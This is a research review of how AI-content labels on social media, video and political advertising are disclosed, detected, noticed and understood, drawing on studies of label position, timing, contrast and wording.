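A declaration can cover AI use that leaves no trace in the file, but it depends on the creator's honesty and judgement. One of the two creators LeeYouk interviewed had used AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout. The creator had not disclosed this because the edits seemed minor and a label might make viewers assume the whole post was AI-made and scroll past. Two interviews cannot show how common this reasoning is, but Capterra's *Should Marketers Label AI-Generated Content on Social Media?*, a survey of more than 1,600 marketers, found that fewer than a third consistently labelled their AI-made posts.

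Advertisers may disclose even less. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, reported a Resemble AI study of Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands. Resemble AI sells detection software, so it has an interest in finding undisclosed AI, and its software may have wrongly flagged some files. But even if half the flags were wrong, only about one in 800 AI-made files would have had a disclosure.

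The platforms' rules also leave gaps. In August 2026, X did not require creators to declare AI use. TikTok and YouTube required it for realistic content, and Instagram required it for realistic video and audio but not images. On 2 December 2026, Instagram extended its requirement to photorealistic images and stopped recommending unlabelled posts covered by the rule, according to Sunnetci (2026), in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*. Creators can regain their reach by adding a label or winning an appeal. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, reported that the change also covers Facebook.

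This gives creators a reason to declare AI use, especially as Instagram promises that the label itself will not reduce a post's visibility. But the penalty applies only to posts that Instagram detects, and the company acknowledges that its systems miss some. Followers may also still see the unlabelled post, because the restriction covers recommendations. Caixin's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reported that Douyin and Xiaohongshu, which go further than Instagram, both ask creators to declare AI use, and that Douyin labels suspected AI material itself if they do not. Xiaohongshu reserves the right to do the same.

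Automatic detection works well when it can read an intact mark from a known tool. Without a mark, the platform has to estimate from the picture or sound whether AI made it, and some estimates will be wrong. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 uploads are AI-made, and a detector catches 80 of them but also flags 2% of the 900 genuine ones. Of its 98 labels, 18 would be on genuine content, or nearly one in five. So a detector with a low error rate can still anger many photographers. Reducing false labels usually means missing more AI-made posts.

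Since May 2026, YouTube has labeled videos when its systems detect significant realistic AI use that the creator did not declare. A creator who thinks the system is wrong can change the disclosure unless the video came from YouTube's own AI tools or has Content Credentials showing that AI generated all of it. Letting creators change the disclosure protects people whose genuine videos the system flags by mistake, but someone who has removed the credentials from a fake may be able to remove the label too.

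Hutchinson (2026) reported in November, in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, that X is testing another approach to errors. Its new automatic labels give the reason for flagging a post, so that creators can dispute specific points and X can use their replies to train the system. Instagram now shows a notice before publication when an uploaded file contains signs of AI use. The notice can remind creators who forgot to declare AI use and inform those who did not know the rule, but it will not appear if someone has already removed those signs from the file.

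## Position, size and contrast on phones and computers

People usually have to look directly at a label to read it, even when it is in plain view. The eye sees fine detail only in a central area about two degrees wide, which covers roughly 1 cm of a phone held 30 cm away. Outside that area, people can see shapes, colours and movement but cannot read small print. They are more likely to look at a label if it lies between things they already want to look at.

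### Where people look in a feed, an article and a video

People scrolling through a feed mostly look at the pictures, and glance at the account name or caption if a picture interests them. Instagram puts its "AI info" label beneath the account name, about a centimetre above the picture, so someone whose eyes jump from one picture to the next can miss it every time.

Readers start an article at the headline and follow the text down, and many stop before the end. They can miss a label above the headline because it sits above where they start, and only those who finish the article reach a label after the last paragraph. They come across a label between two paragraphs as they read.

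In a full-screen video, viewers tend to watch a face or whatever is moving, usually near the middle, while captions, buttons and labels are along the edges. Even on a phone's small screen, a corner label is too far from the middle to read without moving the eyes. Participants in Mitrevska and colleagues' study had to move their eyes to read a corner label that was only about 7 degrees from the centre of the picture. On a phone 15 cm tall and 7 cm wide, held at 30 cm, the corner of a full-screen video is about 15 degrees from the centre.

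### Banner blindness

The term "banner blindness" comes from experiments that Jan Panero Benway of Rice University and D. M. Lane published in 1998. They asked people to find information on web pages where a large, distinctive banner held the link they needed, and people often overlooked it. In a fuller series of tests, described in *Banner blindness*, Benway found that people missed banners more often when these were high on the page, far from the other links. The banner's style made little difference, since people overlooked both large and small plain text as well as graphics that resembled advertisements. Animation did not help, and grouping the banner visually with the menu of links helped only slightly.

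When Benway gave one menu item a brightly coloured background, people chose it more often and more quickly, especially when it was first in the list. Slightly enlarging the item's text had no effect, and very large text made people a little more likely to miss it. Colour therefore attracted attention inside the area people were already searching, but size and animation did little to attract it elsewhere.

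In *Banner Blindness, Human Cognition and Web Design*, the design researcher Don Norman (1999) explained the effect by arguing that people have learned where links usually are, so they look there and skip the rest. He suspected that people did see the banner and deliberately scrolled past it, but presented this as an untested theory.

Moving an advertisement should help if people ignore its usual position, but not if they ignore its appearance. *The Pervasiveness of Text Advertising Blindness* tested this with 54 students, who searched a website about Hawaii for facts that were either in the main text or in text advertisements. One version of the site had the advertisements in their usual place on the right, and the other swapped them with the menu on the left. Across both versions, participants found 88% of the answers in the main text, 56% of those in the advertisements at the top, and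 37% of those in the advertisements at the side.

The swap did not eliminate the blindness. It lowered overall success from 67% to 53.5%, and participants got better at finding information in the advertisements only in the standard layout. People evidently recognise advertising by its appearance as well as its position. In an earlier test, Owens, Chaparro and Palmer (2011), in *Text Advertising Blindness*, also found that people missed text advertisements on the right more often than those at the top. Nielsen (2007), in *Banner Blindness*, used eye tracking and found that web users rarely look at display advertisements. Ten years earlier, however, he had found that they tended to click on banners that imitated system messages.

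An AI label shown as a coloured strip across the top of a post may look like an advertisement, so people may skip it. The participants in these tests missed information even though they were actively looking for it, and people scrolling a feed are not looking for an AI label.

### Labels on sponsored articles

The closest precedent for an AI label is the disclosure on native advertising, paid content made to look like the articles or posts around it. Both are short texts attached to something people came to see.

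Wojdynski and Evans (2016) ran two experiments on disclosure labels on sponsored content. According to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*, 242 people in the first experiment read an ordinary news story and a sponsored one, and only 17 (7%) recognised the sponsored story as advertising. The researchers made 12 versions of the sponsored story, combining four label wordings with three positions.

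The second experiment used eye tracking to compare the positions.

| Position of the disclosure | Share of readers who looked at it |
|---|---|
| Top of the page | 40% |
| Middle of the story | 90% |
| Bottom of the page | 60% |

The result for the top position is striking because the US Federal Trade Commission recommended that position for sponsored articles in print. Readers probably went straight to the headline, or thought the space above it was where a banner would usually be. Wojdynski and Evans found that position changed how many people recognised the advertising at least partly by changing how much they looked at the disclosure.

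The 90% figure may overstate the effect of position alone. According to the trade publication Netimperative, the disclosure in the middle of the story appeared in an outlined box. If the disclosures at the top and bottom were plainer, the box accounts for part of the 50-point gap between top and middle.

Even in this experiment, only 17% of participants recognised the article as advertising. If the three groups were of equal size, about 63% had looked at the disclosure, so most of those who looked at it still did not realise the article was advertising. A better position can get more people to look at a label, but the wording still has to make its meaning clear.

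A post in a feed has no middle paragraph where a label could go. In the imitation Instagram feed described earlier, participants credited the picture more often than the disclosure with helping them recognise sponsored posts. The picture is the only part of a post that nearly everyone looks at, which is a reason to put an AI label on it or right next to it.

### Ten designs for AI labels

Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Synthetic Content*, tested AI labels in several positions. They began by listing the choices a designer has:

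- **Sentiment:** a hazard warning such as "Deepfake content", a neutral phrase that mentions AI, or a neutral phrase that does not.
- **Icon and colour:** a red warning sign, a neutral icon, or no icon.
- **Position:** over the picture and hiding part of it, above the picture, or on the picture without obstructing it.
- **Detail:** a short phrase or a fuller description.

The team tested ten of the 54 combinations these options allow. They recruited participants online in August 2024 and kept 911 responses, 81 from a control group without labels and between 62 and 98 for each design. Everyone saw the same eight pictures, framed like posts on Facebook or Instagram. Four were AI-generated or edited, including one of police holding Donald Trump and one of Angela Merkel dancing with Vladimir Putin, and four were real photographs. In the labelled groups, the real photographs carried the label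 too.

Participants rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to believe that AI had made or significantly altered each picture. All ten label designs raised this belief above the control group's level. "Made with AI" at the bottom right had the highest average rating, 3.50. The same words at the top with a diamond-shaped icon averaged 3.46, which was not significantly different. Labels with the word "Deepfake" did worse, partly because some participants did not connect the word with AI. Wording therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as position, though differences between the designs explained only about 0.6% of the variation in belief.

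The experiment measured how readily people accept a label, whether it is true or false. The real photographs also had labels, so greater belief in the labels does not mean better judgement. Some participants wrote that the label had made them reconsider pictures they had thought were genuine.

The designs ranked differently on how much people trusted the label. Average ratings ranged from 3.00 to 3.44, and a detailed description based on Content Credentials scored highest. That design was among the weaker ones at convincing people that AI was involved. Some participants found it too long, and one commented, "You look at the image first each time and the label second." People who trusted a label also tended to trust the platform showing it (correlation 0.73).

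The labels did not significantly change how likely participants said they were to like, comment on or share a picture. These were stated intentions, not observed behaviour, and the control group was small enough that the study could have missed a modest effect. Participants were more willing to comment on labelled political pictures than on labelled entertainment ones, probably more because of their subject than the label.

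Gamage and colleagues did not measure how many people would have noticed the labels unprompted, because participants gave each picture their full attention and the survey asked about the label directly. The team also removed people who wrongly answered a question about what the label contained. The control group saw no label, so this exclusion applied only to people who did, and the measured effect on belief is probably too high for the reason given earlier.

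The group sizes may reflect differences in how often people noticed the labels. The team collected 1,000 responses, or about 91 per group if assignment was even. The group that saw the long Content Credentials description ended with only 62 people, compared with 98 in the group that saw "Made with AI" at the bottom right. Chance in the assignment could explain part of this gap, but more people may also have failed the question when the label was long.

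In their comments, many participants wanted smaller labels, placed in a corner or outside the picture, and disliked those that covered part of it. Others asked for a bolder colour. Based on this research, Mitrevska and colleagues later adopted the bottom right corner as a compromise between visibility and interference with the picture. But while scrolling, people may not notice a label even in a position they like and find credible.

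### Phones and computers

In *Interactive Ad Avoidance on Mobile Phones*, Schmidt and Maier (2022) used eye-tracking glasses to record where 37 people looked while reading news articles on a phone held about 50 cm away. The articles had advertisements between the paragraphs. Participants spent about half of their viewing time looking at the top third of the screen, but the advertisements were mostly at the very top or bottom edge. Readers appeared to identify an advertisement as it came up from below, then scroll it out of the way and read the text beneath it.

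In a second study, 288 people read articles on their own phones or computers. The advertisements measured 300 by 250 pixels on both.

| | Phone | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the screen's width that the advertisement filled | About 79% | About 18% |
| Where it spent the most time | Top and bottom of the screen | Centre of the screen |
| Median time in view | 25.1 seconds | 73.3 seconds |
| Remembered when shown a list | 61% | 67% |
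| Remembered without help | 21% | 28% |

An advertisement that filled most of a phone's width was still harder to remember than one that took up less than a fifth of a computer screen. The shorter time in view on phones probably explains much of the difference. The phone and computer users may also have differed, because Schmidt and Maier recruited people on whichever device they were already using instead of assigning devices at random.

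In a feed, scrolling affects whether people notice a label as much as the label's position within the post does. As someone scrolls down, the top of the post appears first, with the account name and any label beside it. By the time the person stops to look at the picture, that line has moved to the top edge of the screen or disappeared. On a computer with a tall window, the line may stay in view as long as the picture does.

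The distance between the eye and the screen also changes how large a label appears. Vision researchers express this as a visual angle, calculated from the height of the letters, h, and the viewing distance, d:

visual angle = 2 × arctan(h / 2d)

Letters 2 mm high span about 0.38 degrees at 30 cm, a common viewing distance for a phone, and 0.19 degrees at 60 cm, a common distance for a monitor. To look equally large on the monitor, the label needs letters 4 mm high. At 50 cm, the distance Schmidt and Maier used for phones, 2 mm letters span 0.23 degrees, only slightly more than on the monitor.

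On a standard eye chart, the line for normal vision has letters about 0.083 degrees high. A person with normal sight can therefore read 2 mm letters at both the phone and monitor distances when looking straight at them in good contrast. Someone who needs letters three times as large as the normal line could read them on the phone, where they look 4.6 times as large as that line, but not on the monitor, where they look 2.3 times as large. Older people and people without their glasses are the most likely to have this problem. Letters that meet a legal minimum in millimetres look smaller on a monitor than on a phone, and even a large minimum does not help people who never look at that part of the screen.

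### Contrast, clutter and labels that get covered

Designers measure the contrast between text and its background with a ratio based on luminance, L, which runs from 0 for black to 1 for white:

contrast ratio = (L of the lighter colour + 0.05) / (L of the darker colour + 0.05)

White text on black has the maximum contrast ratio, 21 to 1. The international web accessibility guidelines set a minimum of 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text. White letters on a grey halfway between black and white reach only about 4 to 1, and if the letters are half transparent, the ratio falls to about 2.2. Over a pale sky, the ratio is close to 1 and the text almost disappears. Douyin's notice is semi-transparent, so its legibility depends on what is behind it, which can change from second to second in a video. A solid dark box behind white letters keeps the contrast constant.

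Clutter makes even a high-contrast label harder to find. The line around an account name can also hold a time, a location, a song title, a "Follow" button and a menu symbol. A label in the same grey and size looks like another routine detail, and nearby letters make small text particularly hard to read from the corner of the eye. Benway's result suggests trying a coloured background for the label within that line, where some people are already reading, before trying larger type.

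In full-screen video apps, the like, comment and share buttons usually run down the right edge, and the account name and caption cover the lower left. TikTok lets creators disclose AI use with their own caption, watermark or sticker (*Drowning in AI Slop*). The buttons may cover a sticker at the bottom right, where "Made with AI" did best on Gamage and colleagues' still pictures. A disclosure in the caption can also disappear when the app shortens the text. The audit *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found that hashtags and descriptions disclosing AI use on TikTok were often hidden when people first came across a post.

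Reposting to another app can cut off a label. If an app crops a widescreen video (16:9) to fill an upright phone screen (9:16), it keeps only about 32% of the width, and text in any corner is lost. A mark near the centre would survive, but it would cover the main subject of the video. A label that the platform draws around the post avoids the buttons and fits every screen, but it is lost when someone downloads the file. Using a platform label together with a mark in the picture covers both cases, although anyone can still crop out a mark at the edge. One of Gamage and colleagues' participants suggested adding a watermark for this reason.

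### How far the advertising evidence applies

Sponsored-content disclosures and AI labels are often just a few small words near an account name or headline, and people bring the same scrolling habits to both. Advertising research therefore gives good reason to expect that people will notice an AI label more often if it is in their reading path than if it is beside it, and less often if it looks like an advertisement.

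The exact percentages do not apply to AI labels in feeds. The 40%, 90% and 60% come from people reading whole articles, whereas people spend only a few seconds on each post in a feed. In Schmidt and Maier's studies, people were avoiding the advertisement itself, but an AI label is attached to a picture that they may want to see, in which case they have no reason to scroll it out of sight. Banner-blindness tests gave people something to search for, which feeds usually do not. People may also care more about whether a video is real than about who paid for it, or less if the video is only meant to amuse them.

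No published experiment has compared how many people notice the same AI label on a phone and on a computer, or in a scrolling feed and in full-screen video. Gamage and colleagues varied position together with wording, icon and detail, so they could not isolate the effect of position.

A good test would assign people at random to a phone or a computer and to a feed or full-screen video, keep the wording the same, and record who looked at the label. It would need more people than most studies in this field have had. To reliably distinguish a noticing rate of 50% from one of 60%, researchers need about 390 people in each group. With about 83 per group, the average for Gamage and colleagues' labelled groups, they could reliably detect only a gap of about 22 percentage points.

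## When to show a label in video and how long to keep it

Designers of video labels have to choose a time as well as a place, because a label may be on the screen for only three seconds, whereas people can look at a photograph for as long as they like. Designers can show the label before the video, at the start, in the middle or at the end, and either remove it after a few seconds or keep it there throughout. They can also use text, an icon, a spoken sentence or a combination of these.

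### How many seconds people need

Adults read silently at about four words a second, and they have to find the text first:

minimum time = time to find the notice + number of words / 4

If a viewer takes one second to find a label, they need about 1.5 seconds to find and read a two-word label such as "AI-generated". They need just over five seconds for the 17-word notice that Michigan requires on some political advertisements. In three seconds, they can find and read a label of about eight words.

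Research on sponsorship notices in television programmes suggests that these minimums are too tight. *Sponsorship disclosure* (2012) compared a three-second notice, a six-second notice and no notice among 116 viewers. The notice had only about six words, so three seconds should have been just enough, but mainly the six-second version helped viewers recognise the advertising. Because each group had only about 39 people, the experiment is stronger evidence for showing notices longer than for six seconds as the right length.

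Boerman and van Reijmersdal (2016), in *Informing Consumers about "Hidden" Advertising*, reviewed 21 studies of sponsorship notices and recommended showing them for at least three seconds. They also found that few people were aware of the notices, but those who were generally recognised the advertising. The main obstacle was therefore getting people to notice.

### Before, during or after the video

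In the television experiment reported in *Effects of sponsorship disclosure timing on the processing of sponsored content* (2014), viewers recognised the advertising and watched it more critically if a sponsorship notice appeared before or during the sponsored part. A notice at the end of the programme had no such effect, although European rules on product placement require one there as well as at the start.

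Late notices can still be useful. In experiments on covert marketing, people who learned of the sponsorship afterwards adjusted their opinion of the brand, while those who learned of it beforehand did not. A notice at the end of a fake video might similarly lead people to reconsider what they had just seen, if they were still watching.

*Effects of Disclosing Influencer Marketing in Videos* (van Reijmersdal, Rozendaal and colleagues, 2020) describes an eye-tracking study in the Netherlands that compared a notice shown before a video with one shown over its opening. In the study, 272 children aged 10 to 13 each watched one of two sponsored YouTube videos, both more than six minutes long. About a third of the children first saw a ten-second notice on a black screen, explaining that a brand had paid the YouTuber. Another third saw the same words for ten seconds in a black box at the top of the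 picture, after the video had started. The rest saw no notice.

The children looked at the notice for an average of 5.3 seconds when it appeared before the video and 2.2 seconds when it appeared after the video had started. The text had about a dozen words, which an adult would need three seconds to read, so many children in the second group probably did not finish it. Even with nothing else on the screen, children looked at the notice for only about half of the ten seconds.

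Children who saw a notice were not significantly more aware that the video was sponsored than children who saw none. Average understanding was already about 4.5 on a six-point scale, which left limited room for improvement. Children who looked at the notice for longer were more likely to recognise it later, and those who recognised it understood the sponsorship better. Van Reijmersdal and colleagues conclude that an early notice works through attention and memory. But part of this pattern may come from differences between children, since an attentive child is more likely both to read a notice and to spot an advertisement.

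Recognition questions can be unreliable. In the same experiment, a quarter of the children who had seen no notice picked a notice from a list when asked which text had appeared at the beginning.

Kerim and colleagues varied whether an AI label appeared before, during or after image and video advertisements.

### AI notices in political advertisements

New York University's Center on Technology Policy provided an early benchmark for how many people miss an AI notice in a video. In 2024, Scott Brennen and his colleagues showed more than 1,000 people two online advertisements each for fictional candidates in invented county commission races, set in real districts. Brennen described the experiment in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). The candidates appeared to be Republican, Democratic or of no clear party. The advertisements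 carried no notice, the notice in Michigan's law or the one in Florida's.

Michigan's notice says the video was "manipulated by technical means" and that the speech or conduct in it did not occur, but it does not mention AI. Florida's notice mentions generative AI but not manipulation.

As many as 37% of participants did not recall any language about AI afterwards, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. The share who missed the notice could be lower, because someone who read the Michigan version could truthfully answer that it did not mention AI. Participants who saw that version tended to assume that the makers had used video editing, as did those who saw no notice. But more people would probably miss either notice in a feed.

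The notices made participants rate the candidate who used AI as less trustworthy and less appealing, and made them more likely to say they would report the advertisement. Brennen called the effects "pretty small" and attributed this partly to the many viewers who missed the notice. Participants marked down candidates from their own party or with no party, but not those from the opposing party, whom they already rated poorly. This matters to campaigns because many of their advertisements aim to raise money and turnout among their own supporters.

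Participants who saw an attack advertisement without the notice rated the attacker and the target about equally. Adding the notice lowered the attacker's rating and did not change the target's. Participants from both parties still wanted notices whenever a campaign used AI, even for harmless purposes, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*.

The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), the trade body for people who run campaigns, studied the same question through its foundation and presented the findings in March 2026 in a session called *Disclosed But Not Understood*. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes the experiment. The foundation made two versions of an advertisement for a fictional mayoral candidate from the same script, one with no AI-generated material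 and one that used AI for the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different people saw each version with and without the words "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and recorded their reactions moment by moment.

Moment-by-moment ratings are useful for studying timing because they show when viewers react, without any question that might remind them of the notice. Approval fell sharply as soon as viewers saw the notice, while attention to the ad rose. Campaign Trend Podcast's *The Disclaimer Effect* reports that the notice also damaged the credibility of the ad made without AI, so viewers were reacting at least partly to the words.

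Many viewers did not notice disclosure text in small type, while large type measurably reduced trust. Campaigns & Elections gives no percentages or sample size, so these results show the direction of the effects but not their size. They suggest that campaigns have a reason to choose the smallest type the law allows. This affects a growing number of advertisements, since *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a law firm's alert, reports that more than 30 American states regulate AI in political advertising.

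The AAPC has a stake in these findings. Its *Meaningful Disclosure Framework* cites them to argue against general labels such as "AI-generated content", which AAPC members would have to put on their work. The AAPC prefers labels such as "Dramatization" or "Re-enactment", used only where viewers might mistake the material for evidence. The finding that small type goes unnoticed is less suspect, because it gives the industry's critics a reason to demand larger notices.

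### Three seconds or the whole advertisement

In 2026, the advertising research company MediaScience compared brief and continuous AI labels directly, with 900 participants in the United States. One group saw a text label in the first three seconds of a video advertisement, another saw it in seconds four to six, and a third saw it throughout. A fourth group saw an icon throughout, and a control group saw no label. The trade publication Marketing Dive reported the results:

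| Label | Knew AI had made the advertisement | Recognised the brand | Recalled the brand without help | Liked the advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 88% | 54% | 63% |
| Text, seconds 1–3 | 46% | 92% | 60% | 70% |
| Text, seconds 4–6 | 40% | 91% | 61% | 70% |
| Text throughout | 49% | 87% | 61% | 69% |
| Icon throughout | 38% | 91% | 54% | 56% |

Only the first column of results measures whether the label informed people about AI. Brand recognition and recall measure whether viewers remembered what the advertisement was for, and they can be high even if nobody saw the label. These measures are easy to confuse in TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance*, which presents the AI awareness scores as "ad memory". The article also reports that the continuous text increased awareness by 36%. This is a relative increase, from 36% to 49% of viewers, or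 13 percentage points.

Even with text on the screen for the whole advertisement, just over half of the viewers did not know that AI had made it. More than a third of the control group did know, or guessed correctly. The correction used earlier for recognition questions can separate the label's contribution from these guesses:

(0.49 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.20

The continuous text informed about 20% of the people who would otherwise not have known, compared with 16% for text in the first three seconds, 6% for text in seconds four to six and 3% for the icon. These figures don't measure how many people noticed the label, because a viewer can see a label without believing or remembering it.

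The ranking of the labels is less certain than it looks in the table. If the five groups were equal in size, each had 180 people, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 to 23 points for the 13-point gain from continuous text and roughly 0 to 20 points for the 10-point gain from text in the first three seconds. Continuous text did better than no label, but the differences between continuous and early text, and between early and delayed text, could easily be chance.

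Icons were the participants' favourite label, chosen by 42%, but the icon added almost nothing to awareness. This agrees with an older television study by Boerman, van Reijmersdal and Neijens, *Using Eye Tracking to Understand the Effects of Brand Placement Disclosure Types*, which found that a product placement logo alone was the least effective notice tested and a logo with text the most effective.

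MediaScience's main message to advertisers was that labels do not hurt an advertisement's performance. The company has a commercial interest in that message, because it launched its own platform for making AI video advertisements, MediaPET.ai, in October 2025 (MediaScience, 2025). MediaPET.ai also took part in the study, as did the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute, a marketing research centre in Australia. With 180 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more, so finding no significant effect does not rule out a moderate one. For example, 44% of the icon group had a positive attitude to the brand, compared with 51% of the control group.

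The AAPC Foundation reached the opposite conclusion about harm, and each result suits the organisation that paid for it. The advertisements also differed. Viewers may not mind if a company uses AI to sell them a product, but a notice on a political advertisement can imply that a candidate is trying to deceive them.

### People who skip, join late or leave early

Viewers often miss part of a video because they leave within seconds, skip ahead, or see only a reposted excerpt. The best time to show a label depends on which of these is most common.

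| Label | Viewer leaves after five seconds | Viewer starts halfway through | Someone reposts an excerpt from the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, first three seconds | Can see it | Misses it | Excerpt lacks it |
| Text, last three seconds | Misses it | Can see it by staying to the end | Excerpt lacks it |
| Text in the picture throughout | Can see it | Can see it | Excerpt keeps it, unless someone crops it out |
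| Platform label beside the video | Can see it | Can see it | Excerpt lacks it, unless the next platform adds its own |

If 1,000 people start a clip and 200 finish it, a label in the last three seconds can inform at most 20% of them, however conspicuous it is. The other 800 may already have seen the faked scene. A label at the start is shown to all 1,000, but they are still deciding whether to keep watching, and some will leave before reading it.

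Live streams make a single label at the start almost useless, because most viewers may arrive later. Repeating it helps less than one might expect. Suppose a viewer joins at a random moment and stays for w seconds, while a label lasting d seconds appears once every T seconds. If T is longer than w and d together, the chance that the viewer is there for any part of the label is:

(w + d) / T

If a ten-second label appears every ten minutes, a viewer who joins at a random time and stays one minute has a (60 + 10) / 600 chance, or about 12%, of being there for at least part of it. The chance of being there for the whole label is (60 − 10) / 600, or about 8%. Showing it every two minutes would raise these chances to 58% and 42%, and a continuous label would be on screen for every viewer.

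A continuous label that is on screen from the start tends to attract less attention than one that appears suddenly. To both draw attention and stay visible, a label could begin as large text for the first five or six seconds, then shrink and remain on screen. Live streams could enlarge it again at intervals. MediaScience did not test this design, so it is unproven but reasonable to try in an experiment.

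### Spoken notices and watching without sound

A video that makes its false claim in a cloned voice should have both an on-screen label and a spoken notice, because some people listen with the phone in their pocket and others watch with the sound off. Captions help if they include the spoken notice, since people who watch without sound often read them. Blind people need the spoken notice or a platform label that their screen reader can read aloud, because screen readers generally cannot read text that is part of the video image.

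For radio, podcasts and phone calls, the notice has to be audible. A line in a podcast's episode description reaches only people who open it. The AAPC's framework recommends putting a label in the same frame or channel as the content, and suggests the label "Synthetic voice" for cloned or generated speech, but it does not call for disclosure when a candidate agrees to let a cloned voice read their own approved script in a radio advertisement.

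Unlike text in a corner, a spoken notice takes time away from the content. At about 2.5 words a second, Michigan's 17-word notice would last nearly seven seconds, almost a quarter of a 30-second radio advertisement. "This voice is AI-generated" takes about two seconds. Running a spoken notice continuously under someone's speech would make the speech hard to follow, so audio producers have to repeat the notice instead.

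Most tests of audible notices come from research on sponsorship. In one experiment described in a review by Boerman and van Reijmersdal, people who learned before listening to a radio show that a brand had paid for it were more likely to recognise the attempt to persuade them, and thought less of the brand. In another, an online game that promoted a brand had a spoken notice that began after four seconds and repeated every ten seconds. Participants recognised the game as advertising more often with a notice. *Now you see me* (2022) compared visual and audible notices of product placement in music videos.

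The review found no significant difference between spoken notices, written notices and notices that were both, but only two of its 21 studies compared these forms. One of the two, on television news, measured how credible viewers found the broadcast, which does not show whether they noticed the notice. The finding therefore gives little reason to use one form in place of the other, particularly when some of the audience can receive only one of them.

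## Wording, icons and how much detail to show

Someone who looks at a label for a second or two can read roughly four to eight words, so the designer has to choose them carefully or find a symbol that conveys the same meaning in less space. The wording depends on the label's purpose, a question that AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, calls "often overlooked".

### Labels about origin and labels about harm

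A process label, such as "AI-generated", describes how the content was made. A harm label, such as "misleading" or "false", is a warning that the content may deceive. A platform can attach a process label automatically when it finds a mark in the file. A harm label requires someone to check the claim first, which takes time and can lead to a dispute with the person who posted it.

Chloe Wittenberg and her colleagues compared the two kinds in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, which reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Each participant saw one real social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. One post gave the impression that Donald Trump had confronted police officers during an arrest in New York. Some participants saw no label,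 and others saw a small banner below the image. Only the banner's wording varied. Participants then answered unrelated questions to take their minds off the post before rating how much they believed its main claim.

In October 2023, 3,223 people saw either no label or one of four banners. The AI banner described the image as "generated using artificial intelligence". The others described it as artificial and digitally altered, as manipulated or fabricated, or as false according to independent fact-checkers. All four lowered belief. The AI banner lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), compared with 0.27 for the "manipulated" banner and 0.23 for the "false" banner. The difference between the AI and "manipulated" banners was statistically significant, but the difference between the AI and "false" banners could be due to chance.

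These effects are small. If the label did nothing, a random person from the labelled group would be less convinced than a random person from the unlabelled group half the time. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.14 raises that to about 54% of the time, and an effect of 0.27 to about 58%.

The wording mattered more for what people said they would do. The AI banner barely changed how likely participants said they were to share, like or comment on the post, or to look for more information. With each of the other three banners, participants said they were less likely to share the post, like it or look for more information.

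In December 2023, the team tested combinations of phrases on 4,356 new participants. The banner described the image as made with AI, as digitally altered, or as neither, and for half of the participants it also warned that the image "could mislead people". The AI phrase and the warning together lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, while the published estimates imply that their separate effects add up to about 0.44. That shortfall could be chance, but a similar one in how credible participants found the image was statistically significant. Either phrase alone is probably enough to make many people doubt a post, which leaves less for the other to add. Effects on engagement tended to be smaller in this experiment, and the AI phrase alone again made little difference to how people said they would engage.

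Participants rated the AI wording as the best explanation of how the image was made, 0.65 standard deviations above "could mislead people" and 0.30 above "edited or digitally altered". A label meant to inform people about AI should therefore contain the word "AI". Other wordings can leave people unaware that AI was used, as Michigan's notice on political advertisements and the word "Deepfake" did for some participants in the experiments described earlier.

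People also use process labels to judge accuracy. Participants in both experiments said the AI banner helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, although it only described how the image was made. Taking the label as a sign that the content was false was correct here because every image was misleading, but it would be a mistake with an accurate AI-made illustration.

Wittenberg and colleagues tested only Americans, at a time when many people knew little about generative AI, though they cite earlier research that found few differences between countries in how the public understands different terms. Some participants said they had not noticed the banner at first, which probably weakened all the measured effects. The comparison between wordings is still fair because the banners were equally easy to miss.

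### Words that leave people guessing

Platforms often don't know for certain whether AI made a video, and some use labels that express doubt. *The paradox of AI content labeling* (Gong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared "Content generated by AI" with "Suspected AI, please verify" in two online experiments with 760 people.

In the first experiment, 371 people each used an imitation of the Chinese video site Bilibili to watch three short videos about AI, such as a tutorial on making realistic clips with OpenAI's Sora 2. If there was a label, it appeared in small grey type below the title. Participants then rated how much they wanted to avoid similar content on a seven-point scale.

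| Label | Certainty about which tool made the video (1–7) | Wish to avoid such content (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.98 | 3.37 |
| "Content generated by AI" | 5.60 | 3.67 |
| "Suspected AI, please verify" | 3.76 | 4.05 |

The ambiguous label increased avoidance compared with both the clear label and no label. The small difference between the clear label and no label could be due to chance. The second experiment, with 389 participants, imitated Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and included videos that were not about AI and labels that were wrong. The gap between the ambiguous label and no label was 0.88 standard deviations, compared with 0.57 in the first experiment.

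Gong and colleagues explain the result with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two conflicting beliefs. The video looks real, the platform casts doubt on it, and scrolling away ends the discomfort. Participants who reported more discomfort also reported more avoidance, but they answered both sets of questions in the same survey after watching, so the link does not prove that one caused the other.

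The ambiguous label also expressed doubt and asked viewers to check for themselves, while the clear one did neither. It offered no link or method for checking, so some people may have reacted more to an instruction they couldn't follow than to the uncertainty. Testing a third label that said only "Suspected AI" could separate the two effects. The team also measured intentions, and participants could not scroll past a video.

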